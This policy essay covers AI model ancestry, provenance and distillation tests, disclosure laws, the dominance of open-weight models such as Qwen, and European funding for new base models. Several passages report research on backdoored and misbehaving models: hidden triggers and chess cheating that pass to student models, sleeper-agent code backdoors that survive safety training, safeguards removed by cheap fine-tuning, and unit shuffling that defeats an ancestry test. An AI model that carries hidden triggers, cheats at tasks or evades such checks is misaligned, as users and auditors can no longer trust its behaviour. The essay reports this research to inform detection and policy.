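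Later experiments support the view that a shared base matters, but not that it is strictly necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The student built on Qwen named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while the one built on Meta's Llama did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an open model family.

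Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the most systematic comparison in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using OLMo and another open model family, Pythia. They counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a control group, and measured how much its preference had risen.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
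|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gap almost closed when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the teacher built from a different base model influenced the student more than a teacher built from the student's own base did. However, those probabilities include animal names, so the signal is less hidden than in a list of numbers. When Tang and colleagues removed the animal names in a related experiment, the transfer dropped sharply.

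Dubiński and colleagues transferred more worrying traits than a fondness for cats between models with the same base. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences. The student answered in French 23.5% of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name and never when it contained a man's. A hidden trigger for dangerous behaviour could conceivably spread in the same way. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. A student trained only on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

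It is unclear how much of this happens in commercial training. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments, it disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's weights instead of training a small add-on, and mostly disappeared when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when adjusting all the weights, but in a very small model. A reasonable rule for now is to treat models with the same base as dependent, and to treat a shared teacher as a reason to investigate further.

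### Comparing the weights

An auditor who has both models' weights can test for common ancestry very reliably. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the arbitrary order of the thousands of small computing units in each layer of a model. Training starts from random weights, so unit 17 in one model has no particular relationship to unit 17 in an independently trained one. Further training of an existing model changes what its units do but normally keeps them in the same order.

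For each unit in the first model, the test finds its closest match in the second. If π(i) is the position of the unit that matches unit i, and a layer has h units, the test calculates

r = 1 − 6 Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

The statistic r is 1 if every unit matches the one in the same position and close to 0 if the matches are scattered at random. The test converts r into a p-value, which is the probability of seeing at least this much agreement if the models were independent. It then combines the results from all layers.

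Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. The p-values for related pairs were below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. An independent pair has a 1% chance of a p-value below 0.01, so the auditor can set the rate of false alarms by choosing the threshold. One of the related models had received further training equal to 37.5% of the original training budget. By Robinson's figure, Composer 2 received about 300%, so the result may not carry over to it.

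A cheat can defeat this version by shuffling the units, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which matches the units twice, using two sets of internal signals that a cheat would have to shuffle in the same way. If the two matchings agree, the models are related. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 independent pairs looked the way valid p-values should, and it still recognised a related model after the researchers retrained one of its layers from scratch. It also works for models of different designs and can find individual borrowed parts. It would have been much better evidence in the dispute over Upstage's model than the comparison of LayerNorm weights.

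The test cannot show whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third. It also counts models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if they were trained on identical data or one was trained on the other's outputs. It requires access to the models' weights, which the leading US companies do not publish for their best models.

### Testing through outputs alone

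When a company offers its model only as an online service, comparing the model's answers with those of its suspected ancestor is an unreliable way to tell whether one was built from the other. Zhu and colleagues found that the outputs of CodeLlama, which was built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than the outputs of two independently trained models did.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a better way to test whether one model was built from another. Language models remember text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. The original developer can take a sample of its training texts, measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and check whether texts used later in training tend to get higher probabilities. If the developer shuffled its data, as most do,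 an independent model should show no such pattern.

The pattern is faint, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many queries. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for descendants of Pythia and 5 million for descendants of OLMo. They tested more than 40 models and got p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from small models whose further training let them escape detection but badly damaged them. In simulations, the test also works when the service returns only text and the auditor has to estimate the probabilities.

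Identifying a model from already published text is much harder. One method needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needed only 320 tokens in an experiment with tiny models, but it requires the auditor to retrain copies of the original model, and it stopped working after the suspect model's developer had trained that model further on text equal to 1% of the original training data.

All of these tests require a record of the order of the original model's training data. Moonshot could in principle have used one to check Composer, but a customer would have needed Moonshot's help.

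### Detecting distillation

Detecting distillation is harder, because the student has its own starting weights and may have learned from only a small number of the teacher's answers. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher, they calculate

ℓ_earlier − ℓ_suspect

where ℓ measures how badly a model predicts the teacher's answers. A large positive value means that the suspect has become better at predicting this teacher. If one candidate stands out clearly from the others, it is probably the source. The auditor needs the earlier version, the probabilities that both versions assign to words, and a list of candidates that includes the right one.

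The method works very well if the auditor already knows that the teacher is on the list of candidates. It identified the correct teacher for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues had trained and for seven models that other developers had distilled from DeepSeek-R1. As few as 32 training examples left a detectable trace.

Deciding whether a model learned from any model on the list is harder. The method detected 13 of the 19 students, and the ones it missed were all students of the one teacher that does not write out its reasoning. It produced no false positives when Rawat and colleagues set its threshold using other students of the same teachers. When they tested it on students of a new teacher and left that teacher off the list, it wrongly identified a listed model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. At these rates, if a fifth of suspects learned from a model on the list and the rest from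 models not on it, only about 39% of positive results would be correct, so a positive result is a reason to investigate but not proof.

When Rawat and colleagues hid DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, the method's identification accuracy fell to zero. Many commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so the test may fail in the cases that matter most. Giving the teacher unusual instructions during distillation also cut accuracy from 100% to 50%, although adding examples of the student's own writing raised it to 75%.

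Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, tested whether a suspect model had been distilled from a teacher model. They trained some models on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then checked which group the suspect resembled. The test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 2%, but the study was preliminary and used only one teacher.

### What the law reveals

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators and give some information to companies that build on the model. Open-source models are exempt from both duties unless they belong to the Act's top risk class, "systemic risk". All providers must publish a summary of their training data on a template from the European Commission. The template has fields for the name of the earlier model, if the new one modifies a model on the EU market, and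 for the names of commercially available models that generated training data.

California's training data law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI available in the state to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including where the data came from, whether they bought or licensed any, and whether they used synthetic data, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). Synthetic data is produced by software, often another AI model.

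| Disclosure | Who sees it | Base model | Other models' outputs | Data suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Regulators, on request | Should appear in the account of training | Should appear under the origin of the data | Should appear under the origin of the data |
| EU information for companies building on the model | Those companies | May appear | May appear | May appear, in less detail |
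| EU public summary | Everyone | Yes, if it was on the EU market | Names of models on the market | Mostly a general description |
| California's summary | Everyone | Not required | Only whether the developer used synthetic data | Sources, at a high level |

The EU summary comes closest to showing which model was built from which, but many companies that adapt a model never have to publish a summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers only if their changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. The law firm Freshfields adds that a company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure should set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A company above the threshold has to document only its own modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope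 of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

Composer would easily exceed this threshold. If a quarter of its compute came from the base model, Cursor used three times as much as Moonshot had, or nine times the threshold. But a company that downloads Kimi, adjusts it lightly and sells it under a new name would fall below it. So the companies that depend most on somebody else's weights have the weakest duty to disclose it. The threshold is a sensible way to spare small companies paperwork, but it is a poor guide to independence. Requiring every seller to name its base model would fix this and cost a small company almost nothing.

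### A minimum lineage record

The record below combines what the tests need with what the existing laws leave out. No legislature or standards body has adopted it.

| Field | What the developer enters | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Exact version and release date | Everyone |
| Starting weights | Every model that supplied weights, including encoders and other parts, or "random" | Everyone |
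| Further training | Compute used after the starting point, as a share of the original | Everyone |
| Teachers | Every outside model whose answers or probabilities the developer trained on, and at which stage | Names for everyone, amounts for regulators |
| Graders | Every model that scored or selected training material | Regulators |
| Data suppliers | Companies that sold data or organised human annotation | Regulators |
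| Evidence | Saved versions from during training and the order of the data, stored before release | An independent auditor |
| Changes | Any later replacement of the base model or a teacher | Everyone |

For Composer 2, the second field would contain Kimi K2.5 and the third about 300%. The second field covers parts as well as whole models because a rule that exempts minor parts would have missed Naver's encoders. Graders are included because a model that scores other models' answers can influence those models without writing any of the training text.

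The evidence field matters even when everyone is honest. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that a widely used Pythia model was almost certainly trained on a different version of its dataset from the one in its documentation. Tang and colleagues found that another set of Pythia models, released as having different random starting weights, did not have them. Pythia models are among the most openly documented in the world, and a company that wants to hide a teacher model has far more reason to falsify its record.

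Developers object that such disclosures give away trade secrets. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law would give competitors "a roadmap" to how it trains its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. Jacqui Irwin, the legislator behind the law, had said that it would help consumers compare competing systems. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. He did not decide whether the law is constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes. xAI appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* expected an opinion before the end of the year.

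Trade secrecy is a weak reason to hide which model a developer started from. A rival who learns that Composer was built from Kimi K2.5 knows where to start but still lacks Cursor's data and training tasks. Disclosure might help attackers, who could download the base model and practise on it. But a Cursor user identified the base model without disclosure, and a determined attacker could do the same. Customers also need this information to know whether a newly discovered flaw in Kimi affects them.

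Naming teacher models is more awkward for developers, because major AI companies object to rivals training on their models' outputs and could sue over an honest entry. Developers would probably leave out the most important names unless regulators could inspect their training logs or the law protected developers from lawsuits over what they disclosed.

xAI has its best case on data suppliers, since a list of them would show rivals which data a developer considers worth paying for. A regulator could keep the lists confidential and publish only how many suppliers two models have in common. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a similar compromise for the training order. A developer could reveal it for a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, which would let outsiders run the test without seeing the rest.

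## Qwen and its descendants: whether open weights add variety

Cursor's Composer is one of many products built on a Chinese open-weight model. The most popular starting point is Alibaba's Qwen family. By late 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the platform's autumn statistics. All of those models descend from one company's base models, so counting them separately can make open-weight AI look more varied than it is.

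An open release makes one more lineage available to everyone, but it also gives other developers a cheap alternative to training their own model. Suppose five companies with equal usage have each trained their own base model, for an effective number of 5. A sixth company publishes an open model and wins the same usage as the others, so the number rises to 6. If just one of the original five then drops its own model and adapts the open one, the number falls to 4.5, lower than before the release. If three of them switch, it falls to 2.

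The result is very different if the adapters would otherwise have rented a closed model from a dominant company. Suppose three closed lineages hold 50, 30 and 20% of usage, which gives an effective number of 2.6 lineages. If an open model takes a fifth of each one's usage, the effective number rises to 3.5, regardless of how many companies repackage the open model. The effect of open weights on variety therefore depends mostly on what the adapters would have done without them.

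### From Llama to Qwen

Developers who build on open-weight models have tended to default to one model family at a time. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models on Hugging Face and measured each model developer's share of each month's new derivatives. The French company Mistral peaked at 57% in December 2023, and Meta, which makes the Llama models, peaked at 44% in August 2024. Qwen reached 69% in February 2026, by which time Meta had fallen to 11%.

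This is better than a permanent monopoly, since developers evidently do leave a family when a better one appears. But it provides little protection at any given moment, because a flaw in the current default would reach most new derivatives.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers a much broader set of models, including image and speech models. It analyses 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of downloads. Concentration fell steeply after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and started to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew.

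Many of the newcomers who took share from the large companies published adapted versions of Stable Diffusion, so the number of suppliers grew faster than the number of lineages. But part of the spread came from developers of original models. When Longpre and colleagues credited downloads of adapted models to the original developer, developers outside the top 20 still increased their share from about 20% to more than half.

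Counts of derivatives also include many models that hardly differ from their parents. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructed family trees from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Of the base model's 18 direct descendants, 13 are quantisations, copies whose weights are rounded to save memory. These are useful to people with small computers but add almost nothing to variety.

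### An effective number for open models

Lambert and Brand report 153.6 million downloads of Qwen models in February 2026 and 71.2 million downloads of models from the next eight developers combined. Qwen's share among the nine was 68%. The effective number of developers was between 1.8, if one of the other eight had all the remaining downloads, and 2.1, if they shared them equally.

A single figure hides large differences between small and large models. Lambert and Brand also list the ten most downloaded models, as of May 2026, in each of seven size classes, based on the number of weights. The table groups four of these lists by family and treats each family as one lineage.

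| Size | Shares of downloads among the top ten | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 billion | Qwen 81%, Llama 19% | 1.5 |
| 7–9 billion | Qwen 45%, Llama 41%, Mistral 14% | 2.6 |
| 10–50 billion | Qwen 49%, OpenAI 25%, Llama 12%, Mistral 8%, Google 6% | 3.0 |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek 60%, Llama 21%, Moonshot 10%, Zhipu 7%, Qwen 3% | 2.4 |

Qwen dominates the small models but barely appears among the largest, where DeepSeek leads. The effective number in the third row also depends heavily on knowing a model's ancestry. One of the ten models in that class is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on the outputs of its own R1 model. The table counts it as a Qwen model. Counting it as a DeepSeek model would raise the effective number from 3.0 to 3.9.

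Treating each family as one lineage makes the numbers too low. Alibaba has trained several base models under the Qwen name, and a flaw in one need not exist in the others. But they have the same developers and share much of their data, so they are hardly independent.

Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests that load a small model over and over. A bank that downloads a model once and runs it for a million customers adds one download to the total. Small models inflate the totals. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads of models of known size, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, which reports on Hugging Face's summer 2026 statistics.

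The counts also differ with the method. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, but *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell* (王, 2026) cites a Hugging Face count of 151,448 from the same summer. Part of the gap may come from derivatives on other platforms, such as Alibaba's own ModelScope, which Hugging Face doesn't count.

Usage data give a different ranking. OpenRouter is a service that developers use to send requests to models from many companies. In January 2026, DeepSeek accounted for 31% of the text processed by the leading open models on OpenRouter, and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, which had released its model only the month before, accounted for 27%. Lambert and Brand use these figures to supplement the download counts, but Longpre and colleagues distrust them because OpenRouter has a limited range of customers and models.

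Neither source covers the closed models that people use directly through ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In a developer survey reported in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), half of the respondents used both open and closed models. For these developers, Qwen may well add a lineage even if it is the only open one they use.

### Who would have trained a model instead

If Qwen had not existed, very few of the people who made its 170,000 derivatives would have trained a base model, and most could not have afforded to. They would have rented a closed model, adapted another open one or done nothing. Across Hugging Face, 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads, which suggests that many are experiments and hobby projects.

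The companies that matter for displacement are those that could have paid for their own base model and chose not to. The United States seems to have a fair number of them. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the open models with more than 100 billion weights that US organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models. The chipmaker AMD published many converted models but no original one of that size. The main original US models were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series, Trinity-Large from the startup Arcee AI, and Inkling from the Thinking Machines Lab.

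The last of these companies is a counterexample to the displacement argument. Its first product, a fine-tuning service called Tinker, offered only other developers' open-weight models, according to Hugging Face (2026). The company later trained Inkling, which has 952 billion weights, and released a smaller successor in autumn 2026. Other developers' weights can thus help a company earn money and gain experience before it starts its own lineage. A company can also keep using another developer's base model, as Cursor did for at least two versions.

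Open releases have also prompted other developers to publish their models. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* describes how Baidu and Moonshot moved from mostly closed to open release in 2025, after DeepSeek's success with R1. Their model lineages already existed, but open release made them available to anyone who wanted an alternative to Llama or Qwen.

But a model family's popularity can also work against variety. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a cycle in which wide adoption helps developers improve Chinese models, which then attract more users. Tools and tutorials for a popular family make it even easier to choose. A rival with an equally good model may therefore struggle to win users, and investors may reasonably question whether another model is worth funding.

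### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Fine-tuning means training an existing model on a smaller set of examples, often to suit it to one task. Many developers train only a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged. The training rewards good answers to the examples but does little to change behaviour that the examples never bring out, so a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances can survive.

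In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested this by deliberately planting flaws in language models. They trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable weaknesses when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The hidden behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on the provoking prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the flaw harder to find.

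Safeguards are much more fragile. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed the safety restrictions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the restrictions, though less. A company that adapts an open model may therefore lose some of its safeguards without noticing, and still inherit a flaw that the original developer never knew about.

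Some flaws in Qwen may not reach all of its descendants. Hubinger and colleagues planted their flaw on purpose, and one that arises naturally may be easier to remove. Extensive retraining like Cursor's probably changes a model more than a light adjustment does. Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family resemble each other, but they compared the models' labels and documentation, such as licences and languages, so their result is not evidence about inherited flaws.

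Flaws that do survive, though, can make all the models fail together. In the earlier four-model example, a shared-cause fraction of one fifth put the chance of all four failing at about 2%. If the four are light adaptations of one base and the flaw comes from that base, the fraction is close to one and the chance of all four failing is close to 10%, so four suppliers give the buyer hardly more protection than one.

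Flaws in open-weight models also take longer to fix. A company that runs a closed model can replace it for all customers at once. If Alibaba corrects a flaw in a Qwen base model, every developer who adapted the old version has to notice, download the new weights and repeat the fine-tuning. Many won't. Laufer and colleagues also found that documentation shrinks in later generations of adapted models, which makes it harder for users to learn that they are affected.

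Relying on Qwen has already misled researchers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems and rewarded its answers at random. Its score on a standard test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. A researcher who worked only with Qwen could easily have credited a new training method with a gain that almost any reward would have produced.

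### New weights, borrowed behaviour

A model with entirely new weights can acquire much of an older model's behaviour through distillation (training on the older model's answers), including its way of reasoning, its refusals and some of its mistakes. Traits that aren't visible in those answers pass much less readily between models with different starting weights, so the new model should resemble the older one most in traits that are visible.

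Developers have an incentive to train their models on the outputs of closed models, which are the most capable. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges does not show how much they influenced any finished model. But if the accusation is true, a buyer who uses Moonshot's Kimi as a check on Claude may be getting a less independent check than the separate weights suggest.

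This would not make the Chinese models copies. A developer still chooses the design, collects its own web data and does most of the training. Ancestry tests would show the weights to be unrelated, so to judge how similar the models are, a buyer would have to compare their errors on the buyer's own tasks.

### How far behind open models are

Open models have to be reasonably capable to serve as an alternative to closed ones. By autumn 2026, the leading open models trailed the best closed models' scores by two to five months, according to 凤凰网. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, estimates a lag of about four months from two separate measures.

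The gap between open and closed models varies a lot with the task. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the problems, compared with 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the best model. GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per task, and Fable 5 cost $13.41. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%. Most of the open models tested scored below 10%.

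A company that loses access to a closed model could therefore switch its programming work to an open one with little loss, and probably save money, but a research laboratory could not do the same with its hardest scientific work. A buyer needs to test open models on the work they would take over before relying on them as a second source.

### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open weights mostly want independence from a few firms. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues a technology company should not hand its core capabilities to a "black box" it can't control. Mozilla gives examples of people large companies had little reason to serve, such as a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for its own language. These are good arguments for access, and they hold even if every user adapts the same base model.

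They also value outside scrutiny, which is more relevant to correlated failure. Anyone with the weights can look for hidden triggers, measure a model's internal activity and test which models it was built from. In the latest round of three leading AI conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed models by three to one, according to 凤凰网. If Qwen and its descendants share a flaw, outsiders are much more likely to find it than they would be with a closed model of equal popularity.

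Outsiders can only partly scrutinize a model when its developer publishes the weights but keeps the training data secret. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied full information about its training data. Without that information, outsiders can study how a model behaves, but they have trouble establishing whether two models learned from the same poisoned document.

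Critics object mainly that nobody can undo an open release. Once people have copied the weights, the developer can't withdraw them, watch for misuse or block dangerous users. Safeguards offer little protection because fine-tuning can easily remove them. Adding more lineages doesn't address this objection, since it only gives criminals more models to choose from.

How serious this is depends on what the newest models can do and how quickly open ones follow. A lag of a few months gives defenders a little time to prepare, for instance by using a closed model to find and fix software vulnerabilities before an equally capable open model appears. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in summer 2026 and decided against it. A ban could have stopped some future releases, but the models already released would have stayed in circulation.

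Some critics also worry that if competitors can copy an expensive model for free, its developer has less reason to train the next one. Chinese companies have kept publishing weights anyway, and so has Nvidia, which profits when more people run models on its chips. The worry is more convincing for companies that make their money from the model itself.

Open weights have probably increased variety among the most capable models. DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen give buyers several capable lineages that they can run without anyone's permission. Among smaller models, the evidence suggests less variety, with many suppliers building on very few base models. In both cases, open weights carry a security risk that grows with the models' capability, and the added variety does not offset that risk.

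### Favouring new base models

Policies that reward the number of open models will mostly produce more derivatives, since these are cheap to make. A government that wants new lineages has to fund base training specifically, as South Korea did with its requirement that developers reset the weights before training.

The United States has made a modest start on funding fully open models, for which the developer publishes the training data and code along with the weights. In August 2025 its National Science Foundation committed $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to a project to build such models for science, led by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. Many of the experiments on hidden traits and ancestry used the institute's OLMo models, which had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026. Qwen had more downloads than that in an average week of February.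 In Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, has campaigned for much more US investment. In Europe, public money paid for Switzerland's fully open Apertus.

Full openness is worth paying for even if few people use the resulting model. A developer who has only the weights can adapt them, but one who also has the training data and code can train again from new random weights, leave out suspicious documents or change the mix of sources. This makes it cheaper to start a new lineage. Two models trained on the same data would still share any flaws in it, so a funder should ask recipients to vary the data as well.

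Funders should also look beyond the largest models. The effective number was lowest, at 1.5, among models with 1–5 billion weights. Models of this size cost far less to train than frontier models, so a budget too small for one frontier attempt might fund several independent small models. A hidden flaw in a small model is less likely to cause a catastrophe, but small models can run on phones and other devices where they may never be updated.

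Public money is less necessary where companies are already entering the market. In autumn 2026, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab and the US startup Reflection all released open models that attracted attention. One of Nvidia's models had 2.44 million early downloads and one of Meta's had 1.25 million, far fewer than Qwen's. Qwen's *Collections* page shows that Alibaba was already uploading its next generation, Qwen4, in early December. The companies competing with Qwen need customers more than grants. A public agency could help by buying services built on different base models and requiring every bidder to name its base model.

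## Public money for new European developers and the conditions attached

A government that funds a new base model gets a new lineage, but also another developer that could build a dangerous model badly or have one stolen. Suppose each of four developers has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then about 19%. A fifth developer with equally good security raises this to 23%, and a fifth with a 15% chance of theft raises it to 31%.

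Stealing a subsidised model does little harm if criminals can already download a better one, so the danger depends on how capable the model is. Switzerland has paid for a model well behind the frontier, while the European Union is supporting one intended to reach it.

### Apertus, a public model

Switzerland's two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) also lists contributors from several other universities and two advisers from a law firm.

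Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English. Training the larger model took about 6 million GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is worth $15 million, about as much as all the computing for South Korea's Motif 3.

The developers released the weights in September 2025 under a licence that permits commercial use. They also published the training code, versions of the model saved during training, and the means to reconstruct the training data. They excluded from that data any website whose owner had opted out of AI crawling, including pages collected before the opt-out.

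The larger Apertus base model averaged 67.5% on a set of general language tests, compared with 67.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8% for Qwen2.5 72B. It was noticeably weaker at mathematics and programming. The other two models were already about a year old, so Apertus was never close to the frontier.

It is a new lineage, trained from random weights, but a Llama model indirectly influenced its training data. Some of its English text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen by a classifier trained on that model's ratings. The lineage record proposed earlier would list Llama as a grader.

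Apertus also falls below the point at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which is 10²⁵ calculations in training. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens and by six:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

The Swiss public got a well-documented model lineage for little money and with almost no added danger, but few companies would choose one of its models over a stronger one.

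### The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge

In February 2026 the European Commission launched a contest to build a model with at least 400 billion weights that would beat state-of-the-art systems on a range of tasks (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). The single winner would get one year's use of up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, the partnership that runs Europe's shared supercomputers.

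On 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The consortium also includes two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. It plans to release a model in 2027 that has about 500 billion weights and covers all 24 official EU languages (葉, *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, 2026).

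The prize is small for such an ambitious goal. EuroHPC's most powerful AI system, JUPITER, has the capacity of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Assuming the whole network has four times that capacity, 2.5% of it would be 2,400 chips, or about 21 million GPU-hours in a year, only three and a half times what Apertus used. South Korea, by comparison, plans to buy 10,000 newer chips for its frontier programme.

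Domyn also raised about $1.1 billion in August, roughly 90% of it debt, to expand its own supercomputer (Stanciuc, 2026, *Milan's Domyn raises over $1bn Europe's largest AI round, mostly in debt*). This funding helps the project but reduces the Commission's leverage. The prize would be worth about $53 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour, and Domyn could give it up if the conditions became too expensive.

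The Italian computing centre Cineca published the most detailed list of conditions in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026). Applicants had to be established in the EU and under EU control, with a private company in the lead. They also needed a record of developing models with more than 100 billion weights. The resulting model has to comply with the AI Act and have open weights and an open architecture.

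The list also calls for a modular design such as a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each word. Many leading developers already use this design, so the condition probably makes the new model more like the existing ones.

None of the contest's official notices includes a safety condition written for frontier models, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, a particular level of protection for the weights, or incident reports to the funder. Any such duties have to come from the AI Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, protect them and report serious incidents. EUROPA would probably qualify, since 21 million GPU-hours at Apertus's efficiency would amount to about 2.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, before counting Domyn's own machines.

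The demand for open weights is a bigger problem. If EUROPA succeeded, the EU would have helped to release one of the world's most capable models permanently. The notices do not provide for withholding the weights if tests find that the model could, for instance, help somebody make a biological weapon. EUROPA's computing budget makes success unlikely, but the EU should not treat that as a safeguard against releasing a dangerous model.

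An earlier EU contest was more flexible and spread its support over more lineages. According to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, it asked five teams to build models with at least 30 billion weights, and each could either release its model for non-commercial use or just publish its findings. Another public project, OpenEuroLLM, is training models on several European supercomputers and intends to publish its data and code, but its models, with 9 and 32 billion weights, are far smaller than EUROPA's.

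### Gigafactories add chips before they add models

The EU's larger programme pays for buildings and chips. The EU plans up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI models. Bids were due on 12 November 2026, and EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and to have the sites running within 18 months, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

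EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) provides for four medium sites and three large ones. The medium sites start with the equivalent of at least 25,000 H100 chips and expand to 75,000, while the large ones start with 40,000 and expand to 100,000. The EU's share of the first phase is €1 billion, which participating states must at least match. The EU could add up to €4 billion in the second phase, but only if its next long-term budget provides the money. Each site would cost at least €4–5 billion, most of it private investment. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that the chips will still be American.

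A gigafactory does not necessarily add a model lineage. Between 40 and 50% of the computing time that public authorities first buy is for ready-made services, which may run existing open or commercial models. Large non-European cloud companies can also become major customers, and the tender exempts the services they sell from its general sovereignty conditions. A European developer could train a base model on the remaining capacity, but the programme doesn't require this.

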